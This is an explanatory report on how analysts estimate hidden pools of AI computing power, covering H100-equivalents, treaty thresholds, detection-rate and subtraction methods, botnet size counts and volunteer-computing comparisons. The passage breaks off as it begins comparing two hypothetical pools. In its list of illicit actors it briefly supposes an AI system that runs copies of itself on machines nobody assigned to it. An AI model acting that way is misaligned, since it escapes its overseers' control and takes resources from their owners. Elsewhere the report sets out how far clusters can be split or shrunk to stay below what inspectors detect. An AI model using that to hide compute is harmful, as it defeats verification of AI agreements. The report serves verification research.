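# Estimating how much computing power an illicit actor could secretly assemble

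## What counts as covert compute, and how is computing power compared?

Large AI models run on specialised chips, and their developers use thousands or hundreds of thousands of these chips. People who work on AI policy call the chips' computing power "compute". Much existing and proposed AI regulation is based on compute, because only a few firms make the chips and governments can count chips more easily than they can inspect software. This regulation assumes that somebody knows where the compute is. A covert pool is computing hardware that someone uses without the knowledge of its owner, or of the authority entitled to know about it.

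That definition covers two situations. In the first, the owner doesn't know the computers are being used, as when a criminal infects a million home computers with malware and controls them as one network (a botnet), or breaks into a company's servers. In the second, the owner knows but the authority does not, as when a firm imports chips in breach of export law, or a government builds a data centre that it had promised to declare. What counts as covert therefore depends partly on the law in force. For example, a company with 1,000 unregistered AI chips in a warehouse would hold a covert pool under a treaty that required owners to register such chips, but in most countries it currently does not.

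An illicit actor is anyone who assembles a covert pool. Four kinds matter here: a criminal group, a company evading the law, a state breaking an agreement, and an AI system acting without permission, such as a model that runs copies of itself on machines nobody assigned to it. Their needs differ greatly. Criminals mining cryptocurrency can use almost any machine, while a state secretly training a leading model needs thousands of good chips, preferably in one place.

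### Why the size of covert pools matters

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and judging how well the restrictions work requires knowing how much compute China has despite them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) Most of that compute is not covert, because Chinese firms made the chips at home, bought them legally, or rented them in foreign data centres under controls that ChinaTalk describes as weak to nonexistent. The covert part is smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Epoch AI is a non-profit research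 institute whose databases supply many of the figures in this field.

A second group of rules imposes duties based on how much computation goes into a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Regulators depend heavily on developers to report their own totals, so a developer with a covert pool of computing power could cross either threshold and report nothing.

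Proposed international limits on AI would depend much more heavily on the same quantity, because some of them would ban training above a certain size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals. They define a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and reason that every combination of chips above it must be monitored. Inspectors then have to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keep newly made chips from being diverted, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first of these tasks to fail as the threshold falls, since small facilities look like ordinary buildings. They also expect the threshold to need lowering over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. A covert pool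 too small to matter when a treaty is signed may therefore matter a few years later.

### Operations, peak speed and utilisation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, such as the total used to train a model. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations a machine performs per second. The abbreviations look alike, and careless writers swap them, which makes their figures wrong by a factor equal to the number of seconds the machine ran.

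A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Real workloads run slower because chips constantly wait for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs.

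With these terms an analyst can turn a pile of hardware into an amount of training:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI calculates the compute used to train iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation would deliver somewhat more, about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

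Training compute can also be estimated from the model itself. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023 with 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method where the details are public, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Those details are not public for a covert pool, so estimators have to start from the hardware. The typical utilisation figure of 30 to 50% comes from purpose-built clusters, which many covert pools do not resemble.

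Numerical precision also complicates the comparison with legal limits. Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP regardless of precision, so a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic can reach a given total in about half the time it would take in 16-bit on the same chips.

### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Covert pools contain very different machines, and the H100-equivalent (H100e) is a single unit for comparing their computing power. A chip's H100e value is its peak speed divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e.

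Sources disagree about which peak speed to use. Epoch AI now divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, on the grounds that the leading laboratories widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference, while an older Epoch AI estimate used 16-bit speeds. The choice hardly matters for most recent chips, because their 8-bit speed is twice their 16-bit speed, as it is for the H100. It does matter for old hardware, which would make up much of a botnet or a hijacked server room. Where a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *FAQ* substitutes its 16-bit speed. A V100, whose matrix circuits lack an 8-bit mode, would then count as 0.06 H100e, against 0.13 if both speeds are 16-bit. Mixing the two definitions also causes errors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) converts 1.1 million H100e into 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, and dividing that by the H100's 16-bit speed would make the data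 centre appear twice its true size.

The larger problem is that a ratio of arithmetic speeds ignores how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read that memory, how quickly chips can exchange data with one another, and how good the software is. When US rules limited the speed of links between chips in 2022, Nvidia made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with slower links and nearly the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk counts 116,423 H800s as 116,423 H100e, as the definition requires, despite the slower links. This omission matters far more for a botnet, whose machines may add up to a large number of H100e but exchange data over home internet connections.

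### Training and inference

Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters on data, and inference runs the finished model to get output. How well the H100e describes a pool depends on whether the illicit actor plans to use it for training or inference.

In training, many chips work on one calculation and must keep exchanging results, so speed depends heavily on the links between them. Memory must hold the parameters and the running records used to adjust them, which together take several times the space of the parameters alone. With good links and enough memory, arithmetic speed determines how fast training runs, which is why Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training.

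Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, and it is easier to split up because each copy of the model can run alone on one chip or a few. Memory speed is often the bottleneck, since the chip has to read the parameters from memory for each new token. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8-bit form, an H100 can do enough arithmetic for some 14,000 tokens per second. But its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to Nvidia's specification, so it can read the parameters only about 48 times per second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens per second. An operator who serves many users at once can use each reading for all of them and recover much of the lost throughput.

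The measure can be very misleading, as with Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and by the same calculation it would give a single user about 57 tokens per second. ChinaTalk calls it arguably the more powerful chip for serving inference. Chinese buyers probably bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total.

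AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI development, treats processing speed as a strong proxy for inference as well as for training. That assumption now looks less safe for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips. Its *AI chips* reports that inference capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An estimate in H100e is a fair first guide to what a well-connected pool could train, but it needs correcting for inference, sometimes upwards.

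### How large is large?

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The chips' combined speed was also about 20 million H100e, because slower and faster chips happened to balance out, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million chips and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. ChinaTalk counts more H20s than that in China, so Koopmanschap and Barten's figures make more sense as H100e.

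The stock has grown a good deal since then. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world total will be around 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. This extrapolation covers only dedicated AI chips. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary processors and phones, which make up most botnets.

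The largest data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100e, with 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e, so one kilowatt per H100e is a usable rule of thumb. Colossus 2 has newer chips and uses slightly less power per H100e.

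The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so developers have very probably passed 10^27 FLOP since then without publishing the figure.

Proposed bans start far lower. The strictest in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor both training from 10^22 FLOP and any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. The table converts the thresholds into hardware, assuming a 90-day run, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

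| Line | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | 3 |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10^24 | 320 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre, ban | 10^27 | 320,000 |

On the same assumptions, all of Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, though operators usually divide such a site among many jobs. 320 H100e is about 1/60,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025. It would draw around a third of a megawatt, well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably identify a data centre.

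An illicit actor can also use fewer chips and train for longer. The 10^24 FLOP training run takes 45 days with 640 H100e, half a year with 160, and about five years with 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

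## How is the size of a hidden pool estimated?

Estimators can't count the machines in a covert pool directly, so they rely on indirect evidence, mostly using four methods. They scale up from the cases investigators have found, subtract the chips they can trace from the total manufactured, estimate how large a facility could grow before someone noticed it, or extrapolate from similar pools that researchers have measured.

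Some of these methods produce a best estimate, the middle of the range that the estimator considers plausible. Others produce an upper bound, a size that the pool almost certainly does not exceed. The true size may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. Treaty inspectors need an upper bound because they have to rule out a violation. An analyst comparing two countries' compute needs a best estimate, because an upper bound would badly exaggerate the size of the pool.

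### Scaling up detected cases

If investigators have found 1,000 smuggled chips, and they find a quarter of all smuggled chips, then smugglers have moved 4,000. The general rule is:

total = amount detected ÷ detection rate

The difficulty lies in the detection rate, since measuring it requires some knowledge of the cases that nobody detected.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of frauds at large American companies that are detected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of these companies, collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. New auditors, journalists and investors then examined its former clients far more closely than other firms. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the scandal came to light in the two groups. Earlier research had found Andersen's clients no worse than other auditors'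 clients. If both groups committed fraud equally often, normal scrutiny would have missed the extra frauds found among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the rate of discovery at other firms by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

Even the closer scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so 0.33 is an upper bound on the detection rate, and dividing the number of detected frauds by it gives a lower bound on the total. The rate also depends on what counts as fraud, and was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed and 0.52 for cases in which the US securities regulator took enforcement action.

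There has been no such natural experiment for covert compute, so estimators borrow detection rates from other offences. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling to China, uses a median detection rate of 25%, influenced by figures of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, while a note gives 10 to 60%. If 10% of smuggled chips are detected, the true total is ten times the number detected, and if 80% are, it is 1.25 times, so the choice of rate alone can change the estimate eightfold.

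Another weakness of borrowed rates is that they usually measure the share of cases detected, but the estimate requires the share of chips detected. Large schemes probably leave more evidence than small ones, so investigators who find a quarter of the schemes may have found more than half of the chips. Dividing the number of chips found by 25% would then overstate the total.

The method also fails where investigators have found nothing, because zero divided by any detection rate is zero. A lack of cases can still support an upper bound. If investigators had a 25% chance of finding each pool, independently of the others, their chance of missing all of ten pools would be 0.75^10, or about 6%. Having found none, they could conclude that more than ten pools were unlikely, but they could not tell whether there were five or none.

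### Subtracting traced chips

Because few companies design AI chips, an estimator can add up their production and subtract every chip with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million H100e, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million went to China, smaller companies, and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million H100e untraced. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

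The figure of a million is partly a judgement about what further tracing would find. A stricter bound would use the whole 4.5 million, but even that depends on a production total that is itself an estimate. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. Epoch checked its results against figures from Nvidia's chief executive. It had estimated 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips through October 2025, while Nvidia's figure was 3 million. A Blackwell chip is well over twice as fast as an H100, so the gap amounts to more than a million H100e. Epoch overestimated the older Hopper generation, at 4.3 million chips against Nvidia's 4 million, which cancels part of the gap. Still, a 5% error in the world total would be as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten are trying to bound.

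Most untraced chips are also not hidden. Epoch AI's category of "other" owners includes CoreWeave, a well-known company that rents out AI chips and has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. It also includes dozens of smaller cloud firms, state-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. Some chips are still with the firms that assemble servers, and others are not installed for weeks or months.

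Subtraction works best for new hardware that somebody has kept out of the records. It misses hijacked servers because they have known owners and so count as traced. It also misses home computers and phones, since nobody keeps ownership records for them.

### Asking what somebody would notice

A large data centre needs a big power supply and conspicuous cooling equipment, so an estimator can ask how large a site could be before these revealed it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10,000 H100e for an operator who makes no effort to hide. For one who does, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips.

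This method estimates only how much computing power an illicit actor could hide, not whether the actor could get the chips. It also depends on good information about what inspectors can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

The result is an upper bound on the size of one site, not on the number of sites. A state could have a million chips in 200 clusters of 5,000, each below the limit. But it would still have to obtain the million chips, which subtraction can help detect, and each additional site would add a chance of exposure. If each of the 200 sites had a 2% chance of discovery, independently of the rest, inspectors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

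### Reasoning from comparable pools

Where there are no cases to scale up and no production records to subtract from, an estimator can start with a pool of similar machines that somebody has measured. Volunteer computing is a useful comparison for botnets. In volunteer computing, people lend their idle computers to scientific projects over the internet, so the hardware resembles a botnet's and its operators can measure it openly. David Anderson (2011), in *The Limits of Volunteer Computing*, reported 800,000 computers, available 65% of the time on average, with a combined speed of 14 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 17.5 billion operations per second for each computer, and the whole pool had roughly the arithmetic speed of 14 H100s. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because scientific programs usually work with more precise numbers than AI models do.)

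An estimator who applies such figures to a botnet has to correct for the differences. Home computers have become much faster since 2011, and many now contain graphics cards suited to AI. Unlike volunteers, the owners of infected computers haven't agreed to lend them and may remove the malware. Researchers can also measure only the botnets they have found, which may be larger or more carelessly run than the rest, so comparisons between botnets are subject to selection bias.

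Anderson's figures also show that an upper bound can be far above the actual number. He estimated that the world had 1.5 billion personal computers, all of which could in principle have taken part, but about one in 1,900 did.

### From hardware to usable computing power

Each method yields a quantity of hardware, and only part of its peak speed is usable. The usable part is:

usable FLOP/s = sum over hardware types of (count × peak speed × share of time available × utilisation × efficiency after network losses)

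total FLOP = usable FLOP/s × seconds before discovery

The approach draws heavily on a similar formula for volunteer computing that David Anderson and Gilles Fedak published in 2006. They used measurements of more than 330,000 computers, including their processing power, how often they were available, the limits their owners set and the rate at which they joined and left.

Auditors of legitimate computing use a simpler version of this estimate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute from the same four quantities used to calculate the compute of a training run. The estimate for a covert pool needs extra terms because its machines may go offline and the links between them may be slow.

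The table uses a hypothetical pool of 500 hijacked H100s and 100,000 home computers, each with a graphics card capable of 50 trillion operations per second.

| | Home computers | Hijacked H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined peak speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Share of time available | 27% | 90% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% |
| Efficiency after network losses | 20% | 90% |
| Usable speed (FLOP/s) | 0.8 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^17 |

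The home computers have ten times the peak speed of the H100s but deliver half as much computation, so the formula treats each type of hardware separately. Together they would do about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days. If the owners or the police shut the pool down after six days, the total would be a tenth of that.

### Addresses, infections and machines

The first term in the formula, the number of machines, is the figure that press reports usually give for a botnet, and it is easy to get wrong. The best demonstration is *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009), a study of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details. The researchers took control of Torpig for ten days. Each infected machine sent them an identifier derived mainly from its hard disk, so they could count machines directly and compare the result with the usual count of internet addresses.

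Over ten days, researchers saw 1,247,642 internet addresses but only 182,800 infected machines, a ratio of nearly seven to one, mainly because internet providers regularly give customers new addresses. One machine had 694 addresses in that time. The ratio ranged from 1.75 in the Netherlands to 13.35 in Germany, so no single correction would work everywhere. Germany had fewer than half as many infected machines as the United States, but twice as many addresses.

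Counting IP addresses can also undercount machines, because all the machines in an office or a home may share one address. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 infected machines on private networks behind 2,753 addresses.

Even the correct number of machines overstates what the operator could use at once. On average, 48,532 of Torpig's 182,800 machines were online at any time, or about 27%. Someone who counted every IP address as a machine and assumed they all ran constantly would have overestimated the pool 26-fold. An estimator can enter either 182,800 machines into the formula with an availability of 27%, or 48,532 with an availability of 100%. Using 48,532 with 27% would adjust for offline machines twice. The number of usable machines is even smaller, because each also needs a suitable processor and enough memory, which these counts don't cover.

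The number of infections can exceed the number of infected machines, because one machine can be infected several times. The malware of Hajime, a later botnet, gives each device an identifier that often changes when the device restarts. In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023) found that these identifiers were sometimes less stable than the devices' IP addresses, so counting identifiers would count many devices more than once.

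Few botnets have identifiers as good as Torpig's. Of 14 studies of botnet size that Böck and colleagues reviewed, 13 counted the addresses that appeared within some period, most often a day. Böck and colleagues instead correct for how long each provider leaves an address in place. If an address lasts for a time d and the researchers watch for a time T, then:

machines = addresses × d ÷ (d + T)

If each address lasts one day, a machine accounts for 29 addresses over a 28-day study, rather than 28, because the study begins and ends partway through an address's life. The full method applies this calculation to the range of address durations measured on each provider's network.

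Böck and colleagues tried their method on part of Mirai, a botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices. Over 28 days they observed 37,389 addresses, which they estimated came from 8,654 devices. Another common method, which takes the largest number of addresses active at one moment, gave 2,335. Depending on the method, the same observations therefore gave answers that differed by up to a factor of 16. In tests on a known number of machines, with part of the activity missing from the data, Böck and colleagues' estimate came within about 11% of the true number, while a count of addresses over 30 days was about five times too high.

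Even a better count of devices is not enough to determine the computing power. The same method gave an average of 2,980 Mirai devices on a single day, about a third of the monthly figure, because devices constantly left the botnet and others joined. The daily figure is much better to use in the formula.

### How uncertainty compounds

Every term in the formula is uncertain, and multiplying uncertain terms widens the range of the estimate. Suppose a pool is thought to have 10,000 machines, each with a speed of 0.1 H100e, of which 10% is usable. The product is 100 H100e. Now suppose each of the three figures has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. For the number of machines, that gives a range of about 3,300 to 30,000.

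If the errors are independent, multiplying the three highest values together, and then the three lowest, gives too wide a range (27-fold either way), because all three figures are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. Each figure has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit, so all three would do so together about once in 8,000 times.

Taking logarithms gives the right range because it turns the multiplication into addition, and when independent errors add, their combined spread grows with the square root of their number. This assumes that the logarithm of each figure follows a bell curve, a common choice for quantities that may be wrong by some factor. If three figures may each be off by a factor of three, their product may be off by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. The 90% interval for the pool then runs from 15 to 670 H100e. With five such figures, as many as one line of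 the formula contains, the range would be about 12-fold either way.

This shortcut doesn't work for real estimates, which combine ranges of different shapes and sizes. Estimators instead use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain figure, calculates the result, and repeats the process many thousands of times. In the example, one draw might give 20,000 machines of 0.05 H100e each with 8% usable, for a total of 80 H100e. After 100,000 draws, the median, or middle result, is about 100 H100e, and the middle 90% of results range from about 15 to 670 H100e.

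The simulation's average result is about 195 H100e, nearly twice the median, because a few very large results raise it. Either number could be taken as the best estimate, so an estimator has to state which one a report gives.

Monte Carlo simulation cannot improve the ranges that go into it, and its result depends on how the estimator assumes the errors are related. If whatever makes one figure too high also makes the other two too high, the range in the example returns to 27-fold. Independence also matters when an estimator averages two estimates of the same quantity, because independent errors partly cancel and the range narrows. Epoch AI made two estimates of smuggled chips, one from chips leaving legitimate supply chains, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and one from the resale market in China, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging random draws from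 the two gave an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, narrower than either. However, both estimates use some of the same reported cases, so their errors are probably not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

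## How much computing power have botnets of home computers and devices held?

Botnets are the largest covert pools by number of machines. Several have held more than a million home computers or household devices, and one has held more than ten million. Botnets have little computing power for their size, because most of the machines are slow and many are offline at any given moment.

### The largest botnets since 2007

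The Storm botnet of 2007 consisted of Windows PCs. Gutmann (2007), in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, reported estimates of one to ten million machines. The following winter, Thorsten Holz and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, searched Storm's own network for its members and found only 5,000 to 40,000 online at a time. Microsoft had begun removing Storm from customers' PCs by then, so the botnet had probably shrunk, but so large a gap suggests that the earlier estimates were also too high.

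Estimates of the size of Conficker, which spread among Windows computers from late 2008, also varied. The Finnish security firm F-Secure estimated nearly nine million infected computers in January 2009. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009), Phillip Porras and colleagues at SRI International counted 4.7 million internet addresses for the first version and 6.7 million for the second, but estimated that fewer than one million and three million machines, respectively, were active. They thought the figures in the press were probably too high.

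In 2016, the Mirai botnet infected household devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, 2017) found that it held 200,000 to 300,000 devices for its first few months, peaked briefly at about 600,000 in late November 2016, and then declined to about 100,000.

Operators of many later botnets make money by renting out the internet connections of infected homes as residential proxies to customers who want to hide where their traffic comes from. The US Justice Department dismantled one of the largest, 911 S5, in May 2024. The department linked it to more than 19 million internet addresses but gave the number of Windows computers only as "millions". Torpig's ratio of seven addresses to one machine would suggest 2.7 million computers, but that ratio comes from ten days of observation. 911 S5 grew over about eight years,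 in which each computer probably had many more addresses.

The largest recent botnets consist mostly of cheap Android TV boxes, some of which leave the factory with malware installed. The security firm HUMAN found 74,000 devices in a botnet called BADBOX in 2023 and more than 10 million in its successor, BADBOX 2.0, in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026). HUMAN disrupted a third version in November 2026 but did not give a total number of devices for it.

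Two related botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, became known in 2025 for record-breaking attacks that flooded websites with traffic. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese research group XLab, estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. It called this estimate conservative because the devices are in many time zones and their owners turn them off at night. The security firm Synthient put Kimwolf at over two million devices. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) puts Aisuru and Kimwolf together at one to four million. The US Justice Department moved against both in March 2026, along with two smaller botnets. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) puts the four together at three million devices or more.

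In November 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet of TV boxes that Google attributed to a Chinese manufacturer. Google counted more than 1.3 million devices, and the security firm Trend Micro separately estimated 1.47 million, according to ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges*. Estimates of a botnet's size are rarely this close, but Synthient's founder told Krebs on Security that the true number was probably much higher (*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, 2026). Google also expected the takedown to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices, which XCPE's business partners had infected by other routes.

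| Botnet | Date | Main hardware | Estimated size | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 2007 | PCs | 1–10 million | various, collected by Gutmann |
| Storm | winter 2007–08 | PCs | 5,000–40,000 online at once | Holz and colleagues |
| Conficker | 2009 | PCs | about 9 million | F-Secure |
| Conficker | 2009 | PCs | under 4 million active | SRI International |
| Mirai | 2016 | cameras, recorders, routers | 600,000 at peak | Antonakakis and colleagues |
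| 911 S5 | 2014–2022 | PCs | "millions" (19 million addresses) | US Justice Department |
| BADBOX 2.0 | 2025 | TV boxes and other Android devices | over 10 million | HUMAN |
| Kimwolf | 2025–26 | TV boxes | 1.8 million to over 2 million | XLab, Synthient |
| XCPE | 2026 | TV boxes | 1.3–1.5 million | Google, Trend Micro |

Adding these rows together would count some devices more than once, because several criminal groups often use the same one. Kimwolf, for example, spread largely through the proxy networks that other malware had already installed in people's homes.

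Published sizes also mix counts of IP addresses with counts of infected machines, which can be much smaller. Europol linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality, a botnet of PCs that US authorities disrupted in August 2026, but it had at most a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports that Synthient saw about 12 million addresses for Kimwolf's two million devices.

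Even an accurate count of all the devices a botnet has ever infected can overstate how many it controls at one time. Raptor Train, which a Chinese company ran and the FBI linked to state-backed hackers, infected about 260,000 routers, cameras and storage devices in four years, but had about 60,000 at its peak, according to SecurityWeek. SocksEscort, a proxy network made mostly of routers, infected 369,000 devices over 16 years, but Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* reports that it had about 8,000 in February 2026. Using the lifetime total to estimate SocksEscort's computing power that month would give a figure about 46 times too high.

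### Did Storm outdo the world's supercomputers?

In September 2007 Matt Sergeant of the email-security firm MessageLabs told reporters that two million of the Storm botnet's machines would outperform the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A week earlier Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, had made the more limited claim that Storm had better hardware than the top ten. He compared processors and memory but did not calculate speed. The ten supercomputers had roughly 300,000 processors between them, so Storm had more even at the lowest estimate of its size.

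We can check Sergeant's claim by estimating the speed of each PC. Gutmann took the typical machine to have a single processor core running at about 2.8 billion cycles per second. A core of that period could do two 64-bit operations per cycle, which gives a peak of roughly 5 billion FLOP/s. Two million such PCs would have a combined peak of 10^16 FLOP/s. The Top500 project, which ranks supercomputers, gave the 500 machines on its June 2007 list a combined speed of about 4.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Sergeant's claim therefore holds in theory, since the PCs' combined peak is about twice that speed.

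But the Top500 figure is a measured speed, while the figure for Storm is a theoretical peak that assumes every PC is online. If 27% of them were online at a time, as with Torpig, the peak would fall to 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about half the supercomputers' total. Top500 also measures speed with one large calculation whose parts must constantly exchange data, which home internet connections would greatly slow. Gutmann acknowledged in ABC News' *The Internet's Public Enemy Number One* that supercomputers would probably score higher on the usual benchmarks. The data on PCs also came from a survey of users of the games shop Steam, and gamers tend to own better computers than most people.

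10^16 FLOP/s is about the computing power of ten H100s, which would fit in two ordinary AI servers. The full range of one to ten million PCs is equivalent to about 5 to 50 H100s. With the 40,000 machines that Holz and colleagues found online, Storm had about a fifth of the computing power of one H100, less than the fastest supercomputer of 2007.

The comparison is very different for memory. Storm's computers had two million gigabytes in total, as much as 25,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. But each computer had only one gigabyte, and Windows was already using much of that, so hardly any of the memory could have held part of a modern AI model.

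### What volunteers have supplied

Folding@home is a volunteer computing project that simulates how proteins move. Its membership grew enormously in early 2020, when it began studying the coronavirus. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives its peak speed as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. That speed is nominally equal to about 2,500 H100s, or 1/600 of Colossus 2.

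The project's own scientists, Maxwell Zimmerman and colleagues, published a more cautious estimate in *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale* (2021). They put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, from some 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. Assuming each core ran at 50 billion FLOP/s, the processors supplied about a quarter of the total and the graphics cards the rest. Graphics cards largely explain why Folding@home was so much faster than the volunteer projects that Anderson measured in 2011, whose 800,000 computers together had the speed of about 14 H100s.

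The conversion to H100s probably understates what the volunteers' hardware could have done for AI. Folding@home mostly uses 32-bit numbers, while the H100 speed used here is for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Many gaming cards sold since 2018 also have circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which they run several times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

A covert pool might have less computing power than Folding@home, whose volunteers chose to take part and so left their computers on and put up with the heat, the noise and the electricity bill. Owners who had not agreed would be more likely to investigate a machine that was always busy. Volunteers for a scientific computing project also tend to be enthusiasts with good graphics cards, whereas a botnet is made up of whatever devices are poorly protected.

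A covert pool could also exceed Folding@home's computing power, because it doesn't need volunteers. Folding@home attracted over a million people at the height of a pandemic, out of well over a billion PC owners. A botnet of gaming PCs the size of BADBOX 2.0 would have far more computing power than those volunteers provided, and graphics cards have improved since 2020. No known botnet comes close to that combination of size and hardware.

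### Two pools compared

Applying the general formula to two hypothetical pools shows how much the hardware matters. One pool has one million PCs, some with gaming graphics cards, and the other has two million TV boxes, about as many as in the Kimwolf botnet.

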